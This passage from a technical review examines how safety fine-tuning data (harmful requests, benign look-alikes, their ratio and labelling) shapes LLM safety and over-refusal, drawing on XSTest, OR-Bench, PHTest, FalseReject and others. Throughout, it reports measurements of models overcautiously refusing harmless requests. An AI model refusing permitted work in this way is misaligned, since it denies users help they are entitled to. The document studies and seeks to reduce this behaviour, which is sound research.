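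Harmfulness scores started to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. Examples phrased as harmful questions worked less well than those phrased as harmful instructions. General ability hardly changed. LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% on a reading test without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

After training with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. With so few prompts, that rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but the problem grew as Bianchi and colleagues added safety data. They guessed that one cause was a lack of training examples that, like the XSTest prompts, look unsafe but are safe, paired with helpful answers, but they didn't test this.

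Meta ran a much larger version of the experiment in 2023 while developing Llama 2. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. Two scoring models trained on human preferences rated the answers. The average safety score rose with the amount of safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Meta attributed the steady helpfulness score to having plenty of helpfulness data.

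As Meta added safety data, false refusals also rose on both of its test sets. On ordinary prompts, the rate rose from 0.006% (one refusal) to 0.05% (eight refusals). On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas crack, it rose from 15% to 27%. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have barely noticed the increase. But the borderline rate was 15% even at its lowest, so much of it didn't depend on how much safety data Meta added.

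The model began refusing different prompts at different amounts of safety data. When trained with up to 10% of the safety data, it wrote jokes for a comedy roast on request. At 25% it refused at first but then offered a few mild jokes, and at 50% it offered none. Another prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The model played along at every level up to 50%, but at 100% it declined and objected to calling pineapple on pizza an abomination. Meta picked these examples to illustrate the trend, so they don't measure it.

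In both experiments, safety data made up about a tenth of the training data at the largest setting, although Meta used about 50 times as many safety examples. Both experiments held the ordinary data fixed, so neither can separate the effect of the amount of safety data from the effect of its proportion.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, came closer to varying only the number of examples. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow ordinary instructions, using Alpaca, and then fine-tuned it on harmful requests only. Increasing the number of harmful requests from 600 to 1,800 reduced unsafe replies from 2.75% to 0.70% on 2,000 harmful test prompts, with little gain after the first 1,000. False refusals on 500 harmless look-alikes rose only slightly, from 11.4% to 12.2%.

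The same model did far worse in another of Li and colleagues' experiments. After training on 2,400 harmful requests, it refused an average of 56% of the harmless prompts in five public test sets. Those prompts may have been harder, but the training settings also differed. The size experiment appears to have used a learning rate a tenth as high, so each example changed the model less. They had tried 108 combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes on a single set of 1,200 harmful examples to find settings that neither undertrained nor overtrained the model. The number of training examples is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings.

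### What a larger data set adds

Some safety data sets have hundreds of thousands of examples. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) studied what the extra examples achieve in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests, gave the model DeepSeek-R1 each one with the relevant safety policy, and had it reason about the request. GPT-4o graded the results, and the researchers kept 1,000 examples with top marks, spread over eight categories of harm.

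Fine-tuning on those 1,000 examples raised the average rate of safe replies in all five models they tested. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 35.8% to 90.3%, and the largest, with 32 billion, from 68.4% to 96.1%. Wang and colleagues compared this with SafeChain, an older set of 40,000 examples that also contain reasoning:

| Training data | Safe replies, 1.5B model | Safe replies, 7B model |
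|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with lower grades | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top grades | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using 40 times as much SafeChain data added only about four or five percentage points, while replacing 1,000 SafeChain examples with the best 1,000 from STAR-1 added about 25. Choosing examples for variety can also help. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,200 harmful requests picked to cover as many different risks as possible, it gave unsafe replies to 8.9% of test prompts on average, compared with 13.1% after training on a random 1,200 from the same source.

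These comparisons concern safety, and extra data could still affect false refusals. Li and colleagues measured both errors after training on random samples of 2,400 examples and on the full data sets the samples came from. The two versions of TRIDENT contain only harmful requests. WildJailbreak also has look-alikes with helpful answers. The table gives averages over the safety tests and over the five sets of harmless prompts:

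| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: unsafe replies | Llama 3.1 8B: false refusals | Qwen3.5-9B: unsafe replies | Qwen3.5-9B: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 | 2.3% | 52% | 5.1% | 35% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49% | 2.8% | 40% |
| TRIDENT-Core, 2,400 | 3.1% | 48% | 4.2% | 35% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5% | 51% | 3.9% | 37% |
| WildJailbreak, 2,400 | 17.7% | 37% | 10.2% | 33% |
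| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 29% | 10.1% | 28% |

The effect of a larger data set depends on its mix of examples. When the data contained only harmful requests, more of it made both models slightly safer but, in three of the four comparisons, also made them refuse more harmless prompts. With examples on both sides of the boundary, more data reduced false refusals in both models without making either less safe. But this took over 100 times as many examples with the full WildJailbreak set, which still left more than a quarter of the harmless prompts unanswered.

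Some later experiments mixed safety examples into fine-tuning data meant for another purpose. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that each further batch of safety examples improved safety by less, while false refusals on XSTest kept rising. Using more safety examples doesn't seem to cancel the effect of how their answers are written. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), answers that explained the problem led to fewer false refusals than answers that contained a refusal statement, at every set size tested from 256 to 2,048 examples.

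### Changing the mix

To isolate the mix, an experiment has to keep the total number of examples fixed. Li and colleagues did this with 2,400 examples, using harmful requests, look-alikes or half of each:

| 2,400 training examples | Unsafe replies | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 2.1% | 56% |
| Half harmful, half look-alikes | 4.4% | 28% |
| All look-alikes | 27.4% | 18% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests with benign look-alikes halved the false refusals and raised the rate of unsafe replies by about two percentage points. Replacing the other half reduced false refusals much less and increased unsafe replies much more. This supports the guess by Bianchi and colleagues that a shortage of look-alikes contributes to exaggerated caution.

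The model trained only on look-alikes still refused 18% of harmless prompts and replied safely to nearly three-quarters of harmful ones. The look-alikes in this data are somewhat ambiguous, and their answers help with the harmless part of a request while warning about or declining the risky part. They therefore teach some caution as well as helpfulness, so it would be wrong to count them only as training to answer.

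Li and colleagues had arrived at equal numbers through a grid of smaller changes. They combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 harmful requests with 600 to 1,400 look-alikes. With 1,200 harmful requests, the results on their own validation prompts were:

| Look-alikes added | Unsafe replies | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 600 | 1.45% | 4.0% |
| 800 | 1.45% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.10% | 2.8% |
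| 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |
| 1,400 | 1.20% | 1.8% |

The first 600 look-alikes removed two-thirds of the false refusals but also raised unsafe replies from 17 to 29 out of 2,000. Beyond that, the differences are small enough to be partly noise, since the gap between 1.4% and 1.8% is two prompts out of 500.

The grid also contains three mixes that each total 2,400 examples. Moving from 1,400 harmful requests and 1,000 look-alikes to 1,200 of each cut false refusals from 4.2% to 1.4% and left unsafe replies at 1.1%. Moving further, to 1,000 harmful requests and 1,400 look-alikes, cut false refusals only to 1.0% and raised unsafe replies to 1.5%. Equal numbers are a sensible choice from this grid, but the best mix isn't sharply defined. The validation look-alikes came from the same rewriting process as the training look-alikes, which probably explains part of the gap between 1.4% false refusals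 here and 28% on the public tests.

Wang and colleagues tried a similar remedy on reasoning models, but added look-alikes to the 1,000 harmful examples instead of replacing any. GPT-4o wrote harmless variants of the harmful requests with a similar structure, and DeepSeek-R1 answered them. The researchers kept 915 and tested additions of 100, 500 and all 915. Averaged over two models, adding all 915 raised the share of safe XSTest prompts answered from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered the share of safe replies to harmful prompts from 94.0% to 90.3%. Scores on reasoning tests rose from 56.3% to 57.2%. The additions also nearly doubled the total number of examples, so some of the change could come from the extra training.

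Counts can also mislead because look-alikes vary in how closely they resemble the harmful data. Xue and colleagues found that harmless versions of the harmful training requests reduced false refusals more than a much larger number of ordinary examples did. A one-to-one ratio of harmful examples to look-alikes could therefore reduce false refusals a lot or a little, depending on which look-alikes a developer uses.

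### Why a ratio tuned on one model may fail on another

Meta made the mix central to safety training for Llama 3, released in 2024. Its teams collected adversarial prompts, written to draw out a harmful answer, and closely related borderline prompts that the model should answer helpfully. They balanced the two kinds in supervised fine-tuning and used a higher proportion of borderline prompts in difficult risk areas. The higher proportion makes sense given the inequality at the start. Where harmless requests resemble harmful ones more closely, k_h is larger, so it takes more look-alikes to offset the harmful examples.

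Meta then trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on many mixes, and plotted each model's rate of policy violations against its rate of false refusals. The 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data, relative to helpfulness data, to become about as safe as the 70B models. They also had a worse trade-off between the two errors. Meta attributed this to larger models being better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. In preference training, it also adjusted the proportions of adversarial, borderline and ordinary examples by model size.

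This is the most direct evidence against a universal ratio, though outsiders can't reproduce it because Meta used internal tests. An 8B model trained on the 70B model's data mix would probably comply with too many harmful requests, and a 70B model trained on the 8B model's mix might refuse more than it needed to.

Published experiments also show that the same safety mix can affect models differently, even when they are similar in size. Lu and colleagues trained three models on one mix. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B were about equally safe afterward, but Qwen2.5-7B refused 66% of the harmless look-alike prompts in OR-Bench, while Llama-3-8B refused 41%. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 28%, but it replied safely to only 72% of the harmful prompts.

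Adding the XSTest look-alikes to this mix had no consistent effect either. On OR-Bench, it helped Qwen2.5-7B, made no difference to Llama-3-8B, and lowered the share of prompts that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered by three percentage points. Safe replies from that last model also rose from 72% to 77%. The look-alikes seem to have made it refuse more, when they should have made it refuse less.

Li and colleagues chose equal numbers of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes using Llama 3.1 8B alone, then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the same 2,400 examples with the same settings. Qwen refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama (16% versus 28%) but gave unsafe replies to more harmful ones (9.7% versus 4.4%). For both models, this data still beat all the alternatives on Li and colleagues' combined score, which weights safety and willingness to answer equally. A developer more worried about harmful answers might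 prefer to give Qwen a larger share of harmful requests. For example, Qwen gave about half as many unsafe replies when trained on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge, but it refused 35% of harmless prompts.

Earlier training probably explains some of these differences. While developing Llama 2, Meta observed that models needed fewer safety examples if their original training data had been filtered less aggressively for toxic text. This may be because a model that has seen more harmful text can recognise harm more easily. A model may also have been through safety training already, in which case new examples only shift its existing boundary.

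The source of the safety examples can matter as much as their share. In *DataRx* (2026), researchers trained three chat models on school maths problems together with varying proportions of safety data. A small number of safety examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced the success of harmful requests. But a larger proportion of examples from BeaverTails made the models less safe, which the researchers put down to noisy or low-quality answers. Safer models generally refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts.

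Even so, researchers often reuse ratios from earlier work. *FalseReject* (2025), for instance, follows an earlier paper in using 90% general data and 10% safety data for all five of its models, which range from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. Using one split makes it easier to compare data sets, but it doesn't show that the split suits each model. Such ratios are also easy to misread. The 90:10 split is between general and safety data, and doesn't specify how much of the safety data consists of look-alikes. Li and colleagues' equal split is between harmful requests and look-alikes, with no general data.

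Finding a new ratio for a small model takes little compute. Li and colleagues used about one GPU-hour for each training run on the 2,400 examples, so repeating their grid of 15 mixes on another model of that size would take roughly 15 GPU-hours. It is harder to find test prompts that differ enough from the training data to show where the boundary has moved.

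## How borderline examples are found, written and labelled

Borderline requests are rare in everyday use, so a random sample of ordinary prompts contains very few that a model wrongly refuses. Developers who need such prompts for training or testing can have people write them by hand, use a language model to rewrite harmful requests, or run an algorithm that searches for harmless text a particular model refuses. Each method favours some kinds of prompt, and a model trained on the results learns its boundary from that skewed selection.

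### Writing by hand

People who write borderline examples by hand start with a list of forms likely to confuse a model, such as violent verbs with harmless targets, and write a few prompts for each, as Röttger and colleagues did for XSTest. The labels are fairly reliable because the writers know what they meant, and the wording varies more than in machine-written sets. *FalseReject* compares data sets on Self-BLEU, which measures how much the prompts in a set repeat one another's wording. XSTest scored 0.21, and three machine-written sets scored between 0.26 and 0.40.

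But a hand-written set covers only the forms its writers thought of. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* that older sets rely mainly on alarming words. Models also refuse requests that contain none, like a question about how to stop one's wife from using one's computer. Some hand-written prompts are also things people are unlikely to ask a chatbot. One prompt in OKTest, a set of a few hundred look-alikes, is a request to pass a jigger for measuring liquor.

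Writing examples by hand is slow, so handwritten sets stay small and researchers reuse them. For example, Lu and colleagues both trained and tested models on XSTest prompts that look harmful but are not.

### Rewriting toxic requests and putting them to a vote

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built OR-Bench by having a language model write the examples. They used Mixtral 8x7B because it has few safety restrictions, and models with more restrictions won't write harmful requests. Mixtral wrote 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five requests meant to look harmful but be harmless.

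Mixtral's first rewrites were formulaic. It turned a request about stealing a car into one about stealing a car in a film, or asked for bomb-making steps that complied with the law. So the researchers told it to avoid fictional settings and words such as "legal" and "safe", and showed it five good rewrites. This made the prompts more varied but probably also more ambiguous, since such words often show that a request is innocent.

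Three models (GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70b and Gemini-1.5-pro) then judged every prompt, and the researchers kept those that at least two judged safe. The judges sometimes reacted to a single word, such as "illegal" in a question about which kinds of stock trading are illegal, so the researchers had Mistral-7B answer each flagged prompt and restored the prompt if the judges found the answer safe. This step can also let in harmful requests, because a small model may give a vague, harmless answer where a stronger one would give working instructions.

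The result was about 80,000 supposedly safe prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that 1.8% of them are actually toxic. They assume that 10% of the rewrites were toxic before the vote, and that the judges pass 16% of toxic prompts and 96% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 rewrites, 16 toxic and 864 safe prompts would then pass, so 16 of the 880 passing prompts, or 1.8%, would be toxic.

The 16% miss rate comes from a test on only 100 prompts. The reported accuracies imply that about 25 of these were toxic and that the judges missed four. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 5% and 36%, which would put the toxic share of OR-Bench between about 0.5% and 4%. The test was also biased in the judges' favour, because its "true" labels came from a majority vote of three hired workers, one of the researchers and the three-model panel itself.

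### Searching for text that a model refuses

An and colleagues built PHTest by searching directly for prompts that a chosen model refuses. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, so they used three small models with downloadable weights: Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The search looks for a prompt q that maximises

log π(q | c) + β log π(r | q),

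where π is the model's probability for a piece of text. The context c is an instruction such as "A user asks a question to an AI assistant", sometimes with a real user's request as an example, and r is the model's usual opening for a refusal. The first term rewards prompts that read naturally, and the second rewards prompts that make a refusal likely. The algorithm writes the prompt one token at a time and raises the weight β as the prompt grows. If β is too small, the model answers the finished prompt, and if it is too large, the prompt is often really harmful.

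The formula has no term for harmlessness, so An and colleagues cap the refusal term to keep out harmful prompts. They do this because models tend to refuse harmful prompts with more certainty than harmless ones. In random pairs of one harmful and one safe XSTest prompt, Llama 2 assigned the harmful prompt a higher refusal probability 79% of the time. The cap probably also excludes the worst false refusals, which are harmless prompts that a model refuses as firmly as it refuses harmful ones.

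An and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove incoherent prompts, then labelled the rest by hand and discarded the harmful ones. This left 2,069 harmless and 1,191 controversial prompts, including kinds that earlier sets had missed. Some prompts trigger refusals because the model misreads the words, as with a request for a "long-division hack". Others do so because the model applies a safety rule where it doesn't belong, such as treating the purchase of cockroaches to feed a pet reptile as animal abuse. Larger models made fewer errors of the first kind but not necessarily fewer of the second, so misapplied rules may be the better target for extra training data.

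The PHTest researchers say the set may be biased towards prompts that its three source models handle badly. One of these models, Mistral, refused so rarely that the researchers gave it a system prompt telling it to decline anything harmful, so its share of PHTest partly reflects the wording of that system prompt.

*EVOREFUSE* (2025) describes an evolutionary search, which improves prompts over repeated rounds of changes. One instruction is for a language model to add context that makes a harmless request seem harmful, and to explain why the new version is still harmless. The explanation is useful to a human checker, but it can't replace an independent label because it comes from the same model that wrote the prompt to provoke a refusal.

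### Generating prompts from linked concepts

*FalseReject* starts from toxic prompts in eight existing data sets. A large Llama model makes several lists of the people, places, objects and ideas in each prompt, then votes for the best one. The paper calls the chosen list an entity graph. It gives the next stage something specific to write about, which is meant to prevent the repetition common in machine-written data.

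The next stage sets copies of one strong model against each other, and the researchers recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One copy, the generator, tries to write a harmless prompt that looks unsafe. A second, the discriminator, judges whether the prompt is unsafe and explains why. Four other models then try to answer it. If at least one refuses, a third copy decides whether the prompt is a valid example of a false refusal. If no model refuses or the third copy rejects the prompt, the generator tries again using the discriminator's explanation.

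After removing near-duplicates and balancing 44 categories of risk, the researchers had about 15,000 training prompts and 1,100 test prompts. Three people checked each test prompt, but the training prompts went through only the automatic checks. The main bias comes from using one model in so many roles. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet misclassifies some kind of request as harmless, the discriminator and the final check are likely to repeat the mistake.

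Each training prompt comes with an answer that separates the safe and unsafe readings of the request, helps fully with the safe one and explains the concern about the unsafe one. To test this data, the researchers fine-tuned five models that had no earlier safety training. Each model learned from 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, first with ordinary answers and then with answers that include written-out reasoning. The first two result columns show the share of look-alikes it did not refuse, and the last two show the share of harmful prompts it handled safely.

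| Training data | Hard OR-Bench | FalseReject test | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, ordinary answers | 44.6% | 57.4% | 100% | 94.7% |
| The same plus FalseReject | 64.7% | 98.8% | 100% | 95.6% |
| General, with reasoning | 98.3% | 97.3% | 17.1% | 32.9% |
| The same plus FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

With ordinary answers, FalseReject cut false refusals on hard OR-Bench prompts from 55% to 35% and slightly reduced unsafe compliance. With reasoning, the model already had almost no false refusals but complied with most harmful requests, and adding FalseReject nearly eliminated that compliance. The prompts were meant to be harmless, so the gain in safety probably came from the answers, which train the model to look for an unsafe reading and withhold help with it. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained only on look-alikes with cautious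 answers.

The scoring also favours this style of answer. A reply that helps with the safe reading and declines the unsafe one counts as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts, so a model that answered every request this way would score 100% in all four columns. The near-perfect scores therefore don't prove that the model can tell the two kinds of request apart. The comparison was with training on no FalseReject data, rather than training on an equal number of look-alikes from a simpler source, so it doesn't show that the elaborate method of writing the prompts works better than a simpler one.

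### Searching the model's internal representations

The methods above find a false refusal by letting a model respond, or by calculating how likely it is to refuse. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, look at where a prompt lies among the model's hidden states. Their method, RASS, starts from a large pool of prompts made in the same way as OR-Bench, but in seven languages and with two extra categories, malware and politics. It then works as follows:

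1. Several models pick out clearly benign and clearly harmful prompts, which serve as reference points.
2. The target model processes these prompts, and the researchers compress its hidden states into a few dimensions. The benign and harmful prompts form two clusters, and the difference between the clusters gives a direction called a steering vector.
3. The target model processes each prompt in the pool once, without writing a reply. The researchers take the direction from the average harmful prompt to the new prompt and score how well it matches the steering vector.
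4. They keep the prompts with the highest scores. In plots, these lie near the border between the two clusters.

This takes much less computation than generating and judging a full reply to every prompt. It assumes that a straight direction can separate harmful from benign requests, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for every kind of risk. It also assumes that prompts near the border are still harmless, and RASS relies on the earlier vote by other models for this.

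The selected prompts form a test set called MORBench. Llama 2 7B refused 61% of the English prompts in MORBench, compared with 6% of the original pool. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the refusal rate rose only from 5% to 9%.

Pan and colleagues also trained models on 2,400 prompts selected by RASS, the top 200 in each of 12 categories. They used a form of preference training in which GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer and the target model wrote the rejected one. As a comparison, they used prompts drawn at random from the pool. These were the false refusal rates:

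| Model and test set | Before training | Random prompts | RASS prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MORBench | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2, hard OR-Bench | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5, MORBench | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5, hard OR-Bench | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |

RASS did better each time, but only by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, the difference was about 13 in 1,000, which could be chance. The overall effect of training was also small. Chen, Hao and colleagues achieved a far larger reduction in Llama-2-7B-Chat with only 100 look-alikes. The training methods differ too much for a fair comparison, but choosing prompts near the boundary isn't enough to move it far.

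Pan and colleagues conclude that RASS reduces false refusals while preserving safety, but they did not measure unsafe compliance after training. The small drop in refusals could also occur if the model had become slightly more likely to answer all requests, including harmful ones.

### What selection does to the examples

The next table, from *FalseReject*, gives the average refusal rate of the same eight models on five sets of look-alikes.

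| Test set | Prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 12.1% |
| OKTest | 350 | 19.8% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | 14.0% |
| OR-Bench, full set | 80,000 | 6.2% |
| FalseReject test | 1,100 | 40.7% |

The full OR-Bench has the lowest refusal rate, below even the small hand-written sets, because researchers filtered its prompts for safety and not for refusals. FalseReject has the highest, and it kept only prompts that at least one of four models had refused. One of those models, Command R+, is also among the eight models in the table. A high refusal rate can therefore reflect how researchers chose the prompts as much as how badly models behave.

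OR-Bench shows the same effect within a single data set. Its hard subset has about 1,000 prompts that at least three large models had refused. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models used for this selection, refused 9% of the full set and 91% of the hard subset. Cui and colleagues warn that the hard subset exaggerates refusal rates and that the full set is closer to normal use. The selection can also reverse a ranking. Llama 2 70B was used to select the prompts, but the 7B and 13B versions were not. The 70B version refused slightly less than the other two on the full set but more on the hard subset, at 96% compared with 87% and 91%.

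Prompts chosen for one model's mistakes can be easy for later models. Llama-3-70b helped to select OR-Bench's hard subset and refused 38% of it, while its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, refused 3%. Some of that improvement came from a greater willingness to answer any prompt, since the newer model also accepted 30% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, up from 21%. On MORBench's English prompts, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 models refused less than 1%. By September 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found the classic test sets close to saturated for the six models it tested. Look-alikes selected for an old model's mistakes may therefore teach a new model little.

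Selecting prompts that a model has refused can also exaggerate its refusal rate, because refusals are partly random. Suppose a model refuses each prompt of a certain kind 20% of the time, and researchers keep the prompts it refuses at least once in four tries. They will keep 59% of the prompts, and these will have an average refusal rate of 34% over those four tries, although their true rate is still 20%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* used this selection rule with Claude Opus 5 and avoided the error by measuring the refusal rate again with fresh replies.

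Requiring more models to refuse a prompt before selecting it makes the selection less dependent on any one model's behaviour, but it also raises the share of mislabelled prompts. If 1.8% of OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts are toxic, 1,440 are mislabelled as safe. Suppose three or more models refuse half of these but only 2% of the 78,560 safe prompts. The hard set would then contain 720 toxic and 1,571 safe prompts, so 31% would be mislabelled. These refusal rates are invented, but any filter that favours refused prompts will also favour toxic prompts that models were right to refuse.

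Filtering prompts by whether judges agree they are safe has the opposite problem, because it removes the hardest cases. The table shows how often a prompt would pass if three judges each independently had the given chance of calling it safe.

| Chance that a judge says "safe" | Passes a majority vote | Passes a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 30% | 22% | 3% |

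Requiring a unanimous vote removes nearly all of the disputed prompts, the ones that would show a model where the refusal boundary is. A majority vote keeps half of the most disputed prompts but labels them "safe" without recording the disagreement. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70b, two of OR-Bench's judges, agreed on only 82% of prompts, so at least 18% had a split vote.

### When labellers disagree

Labellers agree more often on whether a reply is a refusal than on whether a request is harmful. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), two judge models from different companies agreed on 95% of replies. The second judge failed to assess some of the 270 replies for safety reasons, so the figure may leave out the most sensitive ones. For labels on requests, *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports 92% agreement between two OpenAI models on 2,490 refused prompts. A Claude model and an OpenAI model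 agreed on only 76% of a harder subset. Both the models and the prompts differed, so it isn't clear how much each lowered the figure.

Leaving out a judge that disagrees with the others changes which prompts are labelled toxic. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge for OR-Bench but dropped it because it agreed with Llama-3-70b on only 56% of prompts and with Gemini-1.5-pro on 53%. For example, it labelled as toxic a question about morally ambiguous but not necessarily illegal ways to make money. The three workers hired to label prompts often disagreed, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to judge some of them, and each did worse than the panel of models.

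OR-Bench then counted Claude 3 Opus's refusals of such prompts as errors. Cui and colleagues see the model's strictness when judging prompts as further evidence that it refuses too much. But if Anthropic deliberately set a stricter line, both results would follow from that choice and would not show that the line was wrong. Gemini-1.5-pro's refusals are harder to defend, because it helped certify the prompts as safe yet refused 88% of the hard subset. The other two judges may have outvoted it on some of these prompts, but An and colleagues also found that a model's explicit judgement of harm often matches human labels better than its refusals do.

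Labelling errors matter most near the boundary. In the invented example of the Python question, adding 30 look-alikes with helpful answers gave a net push of −9, just enough for the model to answer. If a labeller wrongly attaches a refusal to one of those look-alikes, its push changes from 0.8 towards answering to 0.8 towards refusing, which raises the net push by 1.6. Six such errors raise the net push to +0.6, and the model refuses. The question about baking bread has a net push of −266.5, and each mislabelled ordinary example changes it by only 0.6, so the model would refuse only if at least 445 of the 900 ordinary examples were mislabelled.

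If a request for a bread recipe is wrongly paired with a refusal, the error produces a large training step at first, because the model gives refusal a very low probability there. But hundreds of correct examples counteract it, whereas a disputed request may have few correctly labelled neighbours. Errors near the boundary are also less likely to cancel out, since labellers who react to the same words will make the same mistakes. An error rate of 1.8% would be harmless if the errors were scattered among recipes and spreadsheets, but in a set made entirely of borderline requests, they all fall where the model is least certain.

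### Dropping, labelling or partly answering disputed requests

Some disagreement comes from different definitions of a benign request. An and colleagues call a prompt harmless if the user's intention is innocent in most cases. Under OR-Bench's definition, a model should reply whenever a safe and plausible answer is possible. The annotators for FalseReject's test set judged whether a careful partial answer would be better than a refusal. The researchers kept only prompts that the annotators found at least partly unsafe or sensitive, including some with more than half of their content in that category. A developer who combines these data sets without relabelling them is training a model on three different refusal boundaries.

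The simplest policy is to drop every disputed request. This makes a test fair to developers whose rules differ, but in training it leaves the model to infer the boundary from clear cases. How the model treats a disputed request then depends on which clear cases the request resembles, rather than on the developer's policy.

An and colleagues keep disputed prompts under a separate label, "controversial". They argue that refusing a clearly harmless prompt is a fault, but that refusing a controversial one may reflect a developer's preference or suit a particular product, such as a chatbot for children. Scoring the two groups separately can also show changes that a single score hides. From Claude 2.1 to Claude 3 Sonnet, refusals fell from 70% to 34% on PHTest's harmless prompts but only from 87% to 62% on the controversial ones. Anthropic's own results on XSTest had shown no improvement between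 the two models. Llama 3.1 70B refused the two groups at similar rates, 6% for the harmless prompts and 5% for the controversial ones.

A label doesn't specify what a model should reply, however. *FalseReject* argues that many controversial requests deserve a partial answer, since a refusal withholds useful information from people with innocent reasons for asking. This works when the safe and unsafe parts of a request can be separated. For instance, a model can explain which shoplifting methods a shopkeeper should watch for without helping anyone evade a particular security system. It works less well when the same facts serve both innocent and harmful purposes, because any answer useful to an innocent user also helps a malicious one. For those requests, a developer still has to decide whether the model should answer or refuse, and label the training examples accordingly.

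## Training on matched harmful and benign pairs within one topic

Disputed requests are especially common in politics. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse only manipulative political requests. In one of their contrast pairs, the benign request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out a 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one tells the model to argue that the force's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation.

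Existing guard models don't make this distinction. For example, the elections category in Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model, covers only false information about how elections work. The researchers therefore had to define the boundary with their own examples.

### Building the data

The pipeline has five steps:

1. A generator expands politics into subtopics, and each subtopic into several specific points.
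2. It writes requests about each point in the voice of a persona. There are 38 personas: ten moderate, seven radical-right, eleven radical-left and ten with other radical views, such as authoritarian ones.
3. It aims for a set mix of lengths, from two words to more than fifteen, because uncontrolled generation produces too many short requests. It also rejects near-duplicates.
4. Qwen3-8B writes its own refusals when given an instruction to refuse, and the guard model WildGuard checks them.
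5. A second generator rewrites harmful requests as pairs, each with a harmful paraphrase and a benign counterpart on the same topic. It makes the harmful version clear-cut 40% of the time, borderline 40% of the time and mixed otherwise.

The simplest version of the data has 32,405 harmful requests with refusals. The researchers also made 36,883 harmful paraphrases but only about 5,000 benign counterparts. In their main test of the pairs, they added only the benign counterparts because the training data already contained harmful requests on the same topics.

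Harmful examples use the ordinary supervised loss, and benign ones use the penalty for departing from the frozen original. If π₀(v) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to token v at some point in the answer, and π(v) is the trained model's probability, the penalty at that point is

Σᵥ π₀(v) log(π₀(v) / π(v)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the original model opens its reply to a benign question with "Sorry" 2% of the time, and count all other openings as a single outcome. If training on refusals raises the 2% to 50%, the penalty is about 0.6. At 90%, it is about 2.2.

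The penalty also changes the training step described earlier. For a benign example, the difference G between the model's probabilities and the target becomes π − π₀, which is zero at the start. Benign examples therefore have no effect until refusals begin to spread to them, and their corrective effect then grows as the model moves further from its original probabilities. But they can only restore the original behaviour, so a model that already refused too much would keep its false refusals. The penalty suited Qwen3-8B because it made few false refusals before training.

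### Requests that drop out of the data

When instructed to refuse, Qwen3-8B failed to produce an accepted refusal in a single attempt for 8,009 of 40,293 requests (19.88%). The usual practice is to discard these requests, which may remove the ones where the model most needs training.

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose recipe López-Ávila and colleagues adapted, gives some evidence that this matters. It compared refusals written under an instruction with a filter that used no instruction. The filter sampled five replies to each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. If a model replies safely with probability α, the request survives with probability α⁵. That is 59% when α is 0.9 but only 3% when α is 0.5, so the surviving requests are mostly ones the model already handles well. Qwen3-8B's average error rate over three harmfulness tests and XSTest was 19.6%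 before training, 21.3% after training on the filtered requests, and 4.5% after training on the refusals written under the instruction.

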